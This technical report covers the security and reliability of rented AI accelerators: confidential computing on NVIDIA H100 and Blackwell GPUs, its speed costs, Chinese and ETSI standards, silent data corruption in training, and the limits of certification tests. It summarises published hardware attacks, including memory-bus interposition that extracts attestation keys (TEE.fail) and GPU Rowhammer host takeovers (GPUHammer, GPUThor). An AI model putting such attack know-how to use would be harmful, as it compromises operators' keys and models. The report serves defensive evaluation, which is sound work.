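In a trusted execution environment, the hardware blocks all outside software, including the hypervisor, from reading or changing the code and data in use. On an AI server, this protection has to cover the host processor, the accelerator and the connection between them, because the model's data passes through all three.

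### One protected area across two chips

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine on the host processor. Gu and colleagues explain that every protected machine gets its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data written to memory and decrypt data read back. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine but can read its memory only in encrypted form. NVIDIA introduced corresponding protection for accelerators with its Hopper generation, and it works only with a host processor that protects virtual machines in this way.

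The host's protection also blocks the accelerator, which normally fetches its data directly from system memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two ways around this. With a bounce buffer, the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in an unprotected part of memory, and the accelerator copies it from there and decrypts it internally. A newer protocol, TDISP, lets the virtual machine accept the accelerator as part of its own protected area, while circuits at both ends encrypt the PCIe link. TDISP avoids the extra copying, but the processor and the accelerator must both support it, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. The B200 server tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still used bounce buffers in June 2026 because it did not yet have TDISP support.

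### ETSI's nine steps

Annex C of ETSI's platform specification gives a general procedure for setting up such an environment. The host and the accelerator each have a security module, which is trusted code running in that chip's isolated area.

1. An administrator asks the platform for a new protected environment.
2. The platform's management module checks, for example, that enough resources are free and that the administrator has permission. It then starts the set-up.
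3. The host's security module measures the host side and creates the protected environment there.
4. The host's module asks the accelerator's module for resources.
5. The accelerator's module measures its own side and creates the environment there.
6. The accelerator's module sends its measurements to the host's module.
7. The host's module verifies the measurements through local or remote attestation.
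8. Optionally, the two modules agree on a secret key for encrypting the traffic between them.
9. The host's module informs the management module that the environment is ready.

Step 8 applies only if the request in step 1 asks for it. Otherwise the platform can isolate the connection, for example by marking data so that it reaches only the right environment. Isolation can stop other software from reading the traffic, but not a person who taps the wiring.

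The procedure also includes no check by the customer. The host's module verifies the accelerator and reports to the platform's management software, which on a rented server usually belongs to the provider. According to Annex D, even the administrators of the operating system and the hypervisor cannot access the finished environment. A customer who wants evidence of this has to request signed reports from both chips separately. Both annexes are informative, so a conforming platform does not have to follow them.

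### How NVIDIA's H100 does it

The H100 goes through a similar sequence, which Gu and colleagues reconstructed. An administrator turns on confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then sets aside a protected region of its memory and activates a firewall on its PCIe side, so the host can no longer reach that region or most of the GPU's control registers. The researchers tested the firewall by reading all 16 MB of registers from the host. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what these fields do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them open is safe.

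Next, the driver inside the customer's virtual machine and the GPU agree on the shared secret from which they derive 44 keys. The H100 therefore always performs ETSI's optional step 8, and does so before the measurement check. Of the 44 keys, 32 belong to eight copy engines, the circuits that move data into and out of the protected region. Each engine has separate keys for incoming and outgoing data, and for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The encryption also depends on a counter that changes with every message, so an old message fails its check if an attacker resends it.

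Finally, a verifier in the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report, and the customer can set the GPU to its ready state. This gives the customer the check that ETSI's procedure lacks. Existing programs run without changes because the driver handles the encryption. NVIDIA states that the driver also encrypts and signs the commands and programs it sends to the GPU.

### What stays encrypted and what is only blocked

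Encryption protects some of the data, so even someone who taps the wire can't use it. The rest has only access control, which leaves the data readable and relies on a firewall to keep others away from it.

| Where the data is | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the customer's virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe | Content encrypted; some control information readable | Content and commands encrypted |
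| Accelerator memory | Readable, behind a firewall | Accounts are unclear |
| NVLink between accelerators | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory and that Blackwell does. The Blackwell benchmark also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but its detailed list of encrypted paths includes only PCIe transfers, commands and NVLink. A buyer who needs memory encryption should get a written answer from NVIDIA. Reading the H100's memory directly would still be difficult, because the memory is in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package carries a high risk of destroying the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

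NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of the eight-GPU mode for the H100 and H200 to gain speed, so a workload's intermediate results cross NVLink in readable form on these servers. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the Vera Rubin generation goes further and puts 72 GPUs and 36 host processors in one protected area.

Encrypting a workload's content still leaves some information about it exposed. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that most of the control information around commands stays readable in the shared buffer. An operator can use it to follow which calls are in progress, and may be able to make the system repeat, reorder or skip some of them. The time a transfer takes can also reveal its size. None of this gives the operator the weights. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the control information too.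 They could not assess the data path that ordinary GPU programs use, one of six, because NVIDIA keeps its software closed.

Confidential mode can also remove useful functions. The Blackwell benchmark reports that this mode blocks the direct route between network cards and accelerators. Data going to another server therefore has to pass through the host, which is a drawback for models that run across several servers. The benchmark did not measure how much time this adds.

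### What protection costs in speed

Published slowdowns range from about 1 to about 40 per cent, depending mostly on the software and on how much data moves between chips.

| Workload | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, well-configured software, four or eight GPUs | B200 | 1.5–3% |
| Inference, standard software without fixes, one GPU | B200 | 34–39% |
| Inference | H100 | 4–8% |
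| Inference with frequent changes of model | H100 | 31–41% |
| Training, eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers, eight GPUs | B200 | Steps take 24% longer |

In confidential mode, the GPU computes at almost full speed, but sending data and commands between chips takes longer. On the B200, each command from the host takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the host sent about 181 commands for every step of text generation, and confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Recording all the commands once and replaying them as a single unit reduced the step to 2.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.50 without protection. Much of the loss with standard software also occurs because confidential mode forces the GPU to wait while the host reads each result. Changing the software to do this reading in the background removes most of the delay.

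Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent, and software cannot remove this loss. Training is affected most because the GPUs constantly exchange results. In inference, the heaviest exchange happens while the model reads the question, so the performance loss was smaller for longer answers. It was 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048 tokens.

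Protection also makes loading a model much slower. The benchmark measured transfers from host to GPU at 51.6 GB per second without protection and between 3.5 and 10 GB per second with it. Loading the 125 GB that the company puts on each accelerator would take between 12 and 36 seconds instead of 2.4. A company that loads its model once a week would hardly notice the difference. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31 to 41 per cent.

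The lowest Blackwell figures come from parties with an interest in the result. Employees of Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing systems, produced the benchmark, and NVIDIA reports minimal overhead in its own tests. But the benchmark also includes unfavorable results, and Chrapek and colleagues, who did most of their work at ETH Zurich, found similarly small losses on the H100. These losses shrank as the workload grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. For steady inference on well-configured software, the loss of speed is no longer a strong reason to go without protection.

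### How a Chinese standard specifies these platforms

The Global Computing Consortium's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods for confidential computing platform* (T/GCC 1005—2025) requires many of the mechanisms that ETSI describes only in informative annexes. A platform must separate protected hardware resources from ordinary ones, prevent unauthorised access to its root key, and check each stage of start-up. It must also answer a remote party's challenge with a signed report.

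The rules for accelerators are looser. They require either access control or encryption on the connection between host and accelerator, so a platform can conform while sending unencrypted weights over PCIe. The standard test is an attempt to capture this traffic from the host or an ordinary virtual machine, so it would not detect that a probe on the wiring could read the traffic. The rules recommend, but do not require, that an accelerator have its own root of trust with measurement or attestation. A customer using a conforming platform could therefore receive a valid report on the host but no evidence about the accelerator.

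An annex awards up to 126 points for the platform's functions but sets no pass mark. Low slowdown in network cards, disks and accelerators is worth up to 15 points, more than the 10 for remote attestation. For accelerators, testers run the same model with and without protection and grade the loss:

| Loss of inference speed | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | A | 3 |
| Over 15%, up to 35% | B | 2 |
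| Over 35%, up to 60% | C | 1 |
| Over 60% | D | 0.5 |

The B200 could get any grade from A to C under this scheme, depending on the serving software, so the grade describes a configuration more than a chip. The test does not cover training.

The scoring table also contradicts the main text, which requires a platform to encrypt the memory of its protected environment. The table lets makers choose either hardware isolation or memory encryption and counts the other as an enhancement. Without encryption, someone who taps the memory wiring can read the data directly. The total score does not show which of the two a platform has, so a buyer should ask for the score on each item.

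### Keeping tenants apart

Confidential computing protects a customer's workload from the software beneath it. Tenant separation protects customers on the same hardware from one another. A platform can have either without the other. For example, an accelerator may separate its tenants well but have no protection against its operator.

Providers can divide an accelerator by space or by time. In a fixed hardware partition, each tenant has its own computing units and its own part of the memory. In time-sharing, tenants take turns on the same computing units, and software has to keep their data apart. ETSI recommends partitions, although they can waste capacity. If a provider divides an accelerator with 288 GB of memory into four equal parts, a tenant who needs 20 GB leaves 52 GB that nobody else can use. Time-sharing avoids some of this waste, but tenants share more circuits, and each shared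 circuit could leak information. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that found isolation problems in partitions too, specifically in NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU.

ETSI's mandatory quotas stop one tenant from taking so much memory or computing time that the others' work slows down or fails, but they do not keep tenants' data secret. ETSI's annex also recommends that an error in one tenant's share should not affect the rest, which some GPUs cannot guarantee. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUThor* that on the workstation GPUs they studied, one uncorrectable memory error stops every running program until someone resets the GPU. NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine such an error to the program that caused it.

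The company rents all eight accelerators, so its main risk from other tenants is that they could read data it leaves behind. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered images and the output of AI models from leftover GPU memory. Destroying the key makes data left in encrypted host memory useless, but readable accelerator memory must be erased. In confidential mode, the H100 deletes its session keys and wipes the protected memory before the host can see that memory again. Neither T/GCC 1005 nor clause 5 of ETSI's specification explicitly requires this.

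### Published attacks

Researchers have recently defeated some of these protections in two ways, by tapping the host's memory wiring and by causing errors in GPU memory.

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published the main attack on the wiring, *TEE.fail*, in October 2025. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first attack to change bits stored in an NVIDIA GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) used such changes to take control of the host, and *GPUThor* then overcame NVIDIA's recommended defence.

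| Attack | Hardware | Access and cost | Result | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TEE.fail* | Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory | Physical access; equipment under $1,000 | Secret keys extracted, including attestation keys from fully updated machines | Intel and AMD: physical attacks of this kind are out of scope |
| *GPUHammer* | NVIDIA A6000 | An ordinary program on the GPU; no special equipment | Accuracy of AI models reduced by up to 80% | NVIDIA: switch on error correction |
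| *GPUBreach* | NVIDIA A6000 | As for GPUHammer | Control of the host; keys stolen and models altered | Covered by the same advice |
| GPUThor | NVIDIA A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | As for GPUHammer; about four days of preparation for a takeover | Control of the host on an A6000 with error correction on | NVIDIA: new security notice in August 2026 |

#### Tapping the host's memory

TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. Identical data can produce identical encrypted values, so an observer who records the memory traffic can learn what some of those values stand for, which Intel (2025) describes as building a dictionary. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, affected an older generation of Intel servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

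A forged host report also undermines the GPU's protection, even though the attack does not break the GPU itself. According to researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025), stolen attestation keys let attackers run AI workloads without any of the promised protection. An attacker needs physical access to only one genuine processor, which can be outside the data centre that the customer uses. A locked server room therefore does not protect the company if someone has extracted a key elsewhere.

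AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because its threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel also maintained that such attacks are out of scope. Both responses match the companies' earlier documentation, but they do not help a customer who distrusts the provider as a whole.

#### Flipping bits in GPU memory

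Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change their content, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to alter data that their program has no permission to access. The attack requires neither physical access to the hardware nor special rights for the program.

The GPUHammer attack changed about 16 bits per gigabyte on an A6000. NVIDIA then recommended turning on error correction, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. Error correction stores extra bits with each small block of data. On these GPUs, it repairs one changed bit in a block and detects two, but with three or more it may repair the block incorrectly without reporting an error. At this attack's rate, two changed bits in the same block are very unlikely, so error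 correction worked as a defence.

GPUThor raised the number to between about 73,000 and 378,000 per gigabyte across four GPU models with error correction off. The researchers tested four of each GPU's many memory banks and found 387 blocks with two changed bits and two blocks with three. With error correction on, the A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error an hour. If each error takes the GPU out of service for 18 minutes, a typical repair time in a cloud, an attacker can make the GPU unavailable for roughly five and a half hours a day.

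The same errors also let an attacker take over the host computer. When the A6000 detects an error it cannot correct, it stops the affected program only after about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for the attacker to gain control of a host that does not restrict the GPU's access to its memory. One of the undetected errors allowed a takeover even with that restriction. After the four days of preparation, the researchers needed less than two minutes to gain unrestricted access to the GPU's memory.

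Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA and the large cloud providers about the problem in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued its notice on 21 August, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), an alert to research computing centres, notes that the problem has no entry in the CVE vulnerability list. A buyer who only checks products against such lists would miss it.

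These results do not directly apply to the company's servers. The affected GPUs are workstation models with GDDR6 memory, though cloud providers also rent them out. Three of the four test GPUs were in a cloud where customers could not switch on error correction. The researchers found no changed bits on the GPUs they tested with HBM, the type of memory in the H100 and B300. They also demonstrated the takeover on a machine with a single tenant, and did not attack another tenant's data. However, the defence that NVIDIA recommended in 2025 failed within about a year, and researchers have studied the newer memory types far less.

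### Which adversaries are kept out today

Confidential computing mainly limits the damage a remote attacker can do. An intruder who takes over the provider's hypervisor still cannot read the weights, but one who exploits a bug in the company's own program can get in just as easily as without confidential computing.

Protection from other tenants depends on the hardware. A tenant with a whole H100 or Blackwell GPU in confidential mode is well protected against others reading its data directly, provided the GPU erases its memory between customers. The Rowhammer results are a good reason not to run valuable models on a workstation GPU shared with strangers, even with error correction on.

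A dishonest engineer who works remotely can see when the company's model is busy and can shut it down. To read the weights, the engineer would need a new flaw in the processor, the GPU or their firmware. Researchers have found several flaws in the host processors' protection, which the makers fixed with updates, so the protection depends on the minimum firmware version the company requires.

Current hardware does not protect workloads from someone with physical access, and even a small criminal group could afford the equipment for the TEE.fail attack. A company that runs workloads on a provider's machines therefore still has to trust the chips' makers and the provider's honesty and physical security. It also depends on nobody having stolen a key from another machine.

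## Detecting chips that compute wrongly or fail

An accelerator can keep data confidential and still return wrong results. Attackers sometimes induce faults, but manufacturing defects and wear also cause them. Encryption and tenant isolation do not address these errors.

### Crashes and silent errors

Some faults, such as a chip losing power, a link breaking or a program ending with an error message, stop the work and alert the operator. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error, so software continues to use that result.

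A silent error is hard to recognise even when it eventually causes a crash. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case at the technology company ByteDance in which a GPU made a mistake while sorting data for different parts of a model. The program crashed later, at a line of correct code, which led the engineers to suspect a software bug. In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, jumped in some runs but not in others, and at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a jump at the same step in every run, so they suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

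One faulty chip can damage a whole training run because the chips combine their results. Typically, each group of chips holds a copy of the same model and works on different training data. Each group computes gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. The groups then average their gradients and apply the average to every copy.

Suppose one of 10,000 copies computes a gradient of 0.001 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and a fault flips the highest bit of its exponent. The value becomes about 3.4 × 10^35. Averaging divides it by 10,000, but every copy still receives a correction of about 3.4 × 10^31. Software can easily catch an error this large, but smaller errors spread in the same way. One defective GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested was typically wrong by less than 0.001.

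### How often chips fail

Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3 is the most quoted source on failures. Meta used 16,384 GPUs and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, according to Lyceum's *GPU Fault Tolerance in Distributed Training*. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) and other papers cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones, and unexpected interruptions came about every 3.1 hours. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that silent corruption caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, or about six. This count excludes silent errors that did not interrupt training.

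In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors during training. They added checks to ByteDance's training software, ran them for 35 million GPU-hours, and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. All 13 GPUs had passed stress tests before entering service, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. This is close to the Gemini team's 2023 estimate of one every one to two weeks, cited in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The rate at ByteDance fell as operators removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second. Other tests found one more faulty GPU that the checks had missed, so the true total may be higher.

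Google's figures cover more kinds of chip. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms.

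### From one chip to a cluster

If each chip has a probability p of being faulty, and faults are independent, the chance that a cluster of n chips contains at least one faulty chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each chip independently has a probability p of being faulty, the chance that all n chips are sound is (1 − p)^n. With Google's estimate of p = 0.001, a company renting eight accelerators has a 0.8 per cent chance of getting at least one faulty chip. With 10,000 chips, at least one faulty chip is almost certain, and the expected number is ten.

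| Faulty chips per million | 8 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 (Google's lowest platform) | 0.25% | 27% | 96% |
| 1,000 (Google's overall estimate) | 0.8% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1,857 (Google's highest platform) | 1.5% | 84% | Over 99.999% |

These figures are rough. Google counted faulty chips found over years of service, so an operator that removes them will have fewer at any one time. But Mitra and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because tests miss some faulty chips. Faults may also cluster in a bad production batch, which would violate the assumption that they are independent.

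A faulty chip errs only some of the time. During training, Google checked accelerators known to be defective and found a median rate of about one wrong output every 45 days. Ten chips erring at that rate would together produce one every four or five days.

### What wrong results do to a model

Some errors fade as training continues, while others do lasting damage. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted calculations in two small models, with 124 and 135 million weights, and compared the results with clean runs. The most harmful errors were in queries and keys, the values that determine which other words matter for the word a model is processing. These errors barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference from the clean runs at the end. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps in the loss that largely disappeared. An operator who watches only the loss could therefore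 miss the most harmful errors while reacting to ones that do little lasting damage.

Experiments on real faulty hardware also suggest that the training loss is an unreliable sign of corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, it found that the weights drifted severely even when the loss looked normal. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* found that the harm depends strongly on how stable training is when the error occurs.

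It is less clear how much damage survives in the largest models. Xia and colleagues tested their protection on models of up to about one billion weights, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) used models of up to 1.3 billion, on a single GPU. The company's model is several hundred times larger.

### Why screening tests miss faulty chips

Operators usually test chips before putting them into service, but many faults appear only in certain calculations with certain numbers. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed faulty GPUs. Some GPUs failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The usual stress tests and diagnostic tools missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs.

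Lei and colleagues detected only two of eight faulty machines with the vendor's diagnostics. They note that an earlier study detected about 70 per cent. Their own machines had already passed stress tests, so those with easily detected faults had probably been removed. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer whose supplier has already screened its chips.

Faults also appear after delivery. Zheng and colleagues found that 25 per cent of the faults they traced appeared in testing before deployment and 40 per cent about a year after deployment. They attribute this to gradual degradation under heavy use. Mitra and colleagues instead emphasise manufacturing defects, some of which cause errors only after a period of service. Either way, a chip that passes on delivery needs retesting later. In Google's data for one server platform, a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12 per cent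 of the defective machines.

### Ways to catch errors and what they cost

Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers but not the calculations that produce them. If a faulty circuit computes 3 × 4 as 13, the memory will preserve the 13. Error correction can also miss changes to stored data. Lei and colleagues found one GPU in which a bit in memory had flipped without triggering it.

The most direct check on a calculation is to repeat it. Repeating everything roughly doubles the computation, so engineers repeat selected parts. Xia and colleagues recompute only the queries and keys and monitor the rest with checks that need less computation. Their method assumes that faults are brief and will not affect both calculations identically, but every faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues confirmed had a lasting defect. Mitra and colleagues think repetition can still work on a defective chip because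 its internal state differs between attempts, though it will miss any error that the chip repeats exactly.

Comparing two chips avoids this problem. ByteDance's SDCHunter, built by Zheng and colleagues, divides a cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares hashes of their results. The comparison requires software that always performs operations in the same order, because computers round after each addition and a different order can change the last digits. SDCHunter has identified 40 defective GPUs. However, it starts only after something looks wrong, so it cannot find errors that never cause a visible symptom.

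#### Arithmetic checksums

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. For matrices A and B, let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and the rules of algebra require that:

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The check finds these sums with less arithmetic. It adds up each row of B to get 11 and 15, then multiplies A by these totals to get 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, its second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the check fails.

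For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while A(B**1**) takes about 17 million once each row of B has been summed. AI training uses numbers with few digits, so rounding can make the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the more precise 32-bit values that GPUs produce internally. With 16-bit values, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to detect it reliably. When a checksum looks suspicious, their system repeats part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

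The same system also uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. The system compares short fingerprints of the two versions, which adds little overhead. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents.

#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state. After a crash, the operator loads the latest one and loses only the work since then. After a silent error, the latest checkpoint may also be corrupted. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every 500 steps, a chip corrupts the model at step 10,200, and the loss jumps at step 11,900. The checkpoint from step 11,500 is already corrupted, so the operator has to return to step 10,000 but can't identify that step from the loss. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that has a visible effect only once in 10,000 steps can corrupt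 ten or more checkpoints. Finding the responsible GPU by replaying the job with older methods could take 2.9 times the computing power of the entire training run.

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Extra stored bits | Wrong calculations; some changes of several bits |
| Vendor diagnostics | Several hours per GPU | Faults that need particular data; six of eight machines in the ByteDance test |
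| Self-test circuits using stored patterns | About 1% of chip area, 1% of power and 3% of speed | Defects that the patterns do not trigger |
| Duplicated circuits | Over 100% more area and energy for the protected part | Errors in unprotected parts |
| Recomputing queries and keys, with monitoring elsewhere | 1.65–6.76% of running time | Identical repeated errors; small errors elsewhere |
| Comparing two halves of a cluster | Under 4% | Errors that never raise suspicion |
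| Checksums and fingerprints | 0.86% when applied to a sample; up to 2.6% with fuller coverage | Unsampled or uncovered operations |
| Checkpoints | Storage, and the work repeated after a failure | Damage already saved |

The figures for self-test and duplicated circuits come from Mitra and colleagues. In large training runs, continuous checks now add little work compared with what one undetected fault can waste.

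### What the standards require

ETSI's platform specification recommends monitoring each accelerator's temperature, power use and similar readings. If these look abnormal, the platform should slow the accelerator down or move its work elsewhere. This can prevent some failures, but Zheng and colleagues found that defective GPUs had the same clock speeds, temperature behaviour and device status as healthy ones, and that their error-correction counts were unrelated to the silent errors. ETSI also recommends a safe mode in which an attacked or disrupted platform runs only the minimum needed for recovery, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

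ETSI's training recovery clause requires the platform to detect abnormalities in chips, servers and the network, and to restore training to the point when the abnormality occurred. It does not define "abnormality". A customer could argue that the term includes wrong arithmetic, but a maker that detects only crashes and broken links could plausibly claim conformity. The clause also gives no method for finding when a silent error began. An informative annex recommends a module that checks whether GPUs and other hardware work "as expected", but it does not mention comparing results.

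The chip specification from the Cybersecurity Association of China (CSAC) requires alarms or logs for "power loss, broken links, damaged firmware and other [等] faults". The test simulates only the three named faults. For any others, including silent errors if the wording covers them, the tester relies on the maker's own account of what the chip can detect.

A third standard, ITU's *General technical requirements and framework for artificial intelligence cloud platform* (F.748.60, 2025), covers the availability of cloud platforms on which companies develop large models. Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese telecom operators supported its development. Its summary describes monitoring of resource use and operating status, prompt detection of runtime failures, alerts and maintenance. The summary does not mention checking whether calculations are correct, although a platform can remain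 available while returning wrong results.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-centre designs, has similar requirements for GPUs. Its *OCP GPU and Accelerators RAS Requirements* covers detecting, signalling, correcting and containing hardware errors so that fewer servers crash.

Neither ETSI's specification nor the Chinese one explicitly requires detection of silent errors, and F.748.60's summary doesn't mention such a requirement. A buyer who wants this protection should specify it in the contract, including which calculations the supplier checks, how often, and what happens to work done since the last successful check.

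### Why attestation cannot detect bad arithmetic

A valid attestation report identifies a chip and the firmware it loaded. A worn multiplication circuit that gives wrong results changes neither, so the chip signs the same measurements as before and the report still passes verification. The accelerator's root of trust in ETSI's design also reports on the integrity of firmware and software, not the results of calculations.

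The company with eight rented accelerators therefore needs a separate test. It could run the same calculations on all eight, using software that fixes the order of operations, and investigate any accelerator whose answer differs. Running its own model on realistic questions would be more likely to trigger a fault than a general stress test, and repeating the comparison regularly could catch chips that deteriorate during the rental.

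## What laboratory tests and certificates show

A customer can compare the outputs of eight rented accelerators, but needs laboratory equipment, and usually the maker's help, to find out whether a chip leaks its root key or boots altered firmware. Most buyers therefore rely on tests done by others. The results are only as reliable as the test methods, and they may no longer apply once the maker changes the firmware.

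### How the Chinese specification tests a chip

The 19 test methods in T/CSAC 024, the Chinese specification for accelerator chips, combine document reviews, trials of functions and attacks.

Twelve of the 19 methods include or allow a review of documents from the maker. A maker can meet two mandatory requirements with documents alone. A document can replace a live query as proof that the chip has a unique identifier, and a certificate can prove the quality of the chip's cryptography. To check how the maker responds to vulnerabilities, the tester reads the maker's written procedure but does not have to examine how the maker handled a real vulnerability.

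Functional trials give more direct evidence. CSAC includes these:

- The tester alters a firmware file and tries to install it.
- The tester builds firmware with a lower version number and tries to install that.
- The tester cuts the power during an update and checks whether the chip recovers by itself.
- For the recommended root key, the tester encrypts data on one chip, copies it to another device and checks that the other device cannot decrypt it.

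A test of rollback protection needs an older firmware release with a valid signature from the maker, but the method does not include this requirement. If the tester builds the older firmware without that signature, even a chip with no rollback protection will reject it because the signature check fails. The power-cut test depends on timing, and the method does not set a number of cuts. If an update takes 60 seconds and a power cut does permanent damage only during one 50-millisecond period, a single cut at a random moment has a 1 in 1,200 chance of revealing the problem.

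In the attack trials, the tester tries to get past the chip's protections, for example by guessing the credentials for a debugging port or reading stored keys. Only two of these trials have a minimum number of attempts. The side-channel trial requires at least 100,000 recordings, and the fault injection trial requires at least 10,000 injections. Both belong to recommended clauses, so a chip can conform without undergoing either. The mandatory trials have no minimum, so a tester can follow the method by guessing only a few passwords.

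For both of the numbered trials, the maker must supply a signal that marks exactly when the operation under attack occurs. This makes the trials harder to pass, because the laboratory does not have to find that moment itself, as an outside attacker would. But if the signal is wrong, the laboratory will measure or disturb the wrong operation and find nothing. The laboratory could guard against this by first checking that the attack works on a chip with its protections switched off, as it should. The specification does not require this check, an independent laboratory or a minimum number of chips.

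The Global Computing Consortium's standard for confidential computing platforms relies even more on documents. All 18 of its tests begin with a document review, and none sets a minimum number of attempts. The standard requires the root of trust to be physically protected against attacks such as fault injection. In the test for this requirement, testers try to read, alter or replace the root of trust's code and data without permission, but no step calls for injecting a fault. A certificate from a national security authority might fill this gap, but the standard only recommends one.

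### What 10,000 failed attacks prove

Suppose a laboratory disturbs a chip's start-up 10,000 times and never gets past secure boot. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p stays the same and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

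(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

A chip with an attack success rate above 0.03 per cent would have failed the test more than 95 per cent of the time, so the laboratory can rule out such rates with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. An attacker may need only one success, and if the rate is exactly 0.03 per cent, another 10,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

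| True success rate per attempt | Chance that the chip passes the 10,000-attempt test | Chance that an attacker succeeds within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.03% | 5% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 37% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 63% |

If each attempt takes one second, including the restart, the laboratory's test takes less than three hours and a million attempts take about 12 days. A chip on which 0.001 per cent of attempts succeed would pass the test nine times out of ten, but a thief who could automate the attack would almost certainly succeed within two weeks.

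The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but success depends on the timing, depth and length of the disturbance. Suppose the laboratory makes one attempt at each of the 10,000 combinations of 100 moments, 10 voltages and 10 durations. If only one combination works, and it works half the time, the test has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that combination will need about two attempts per chip.

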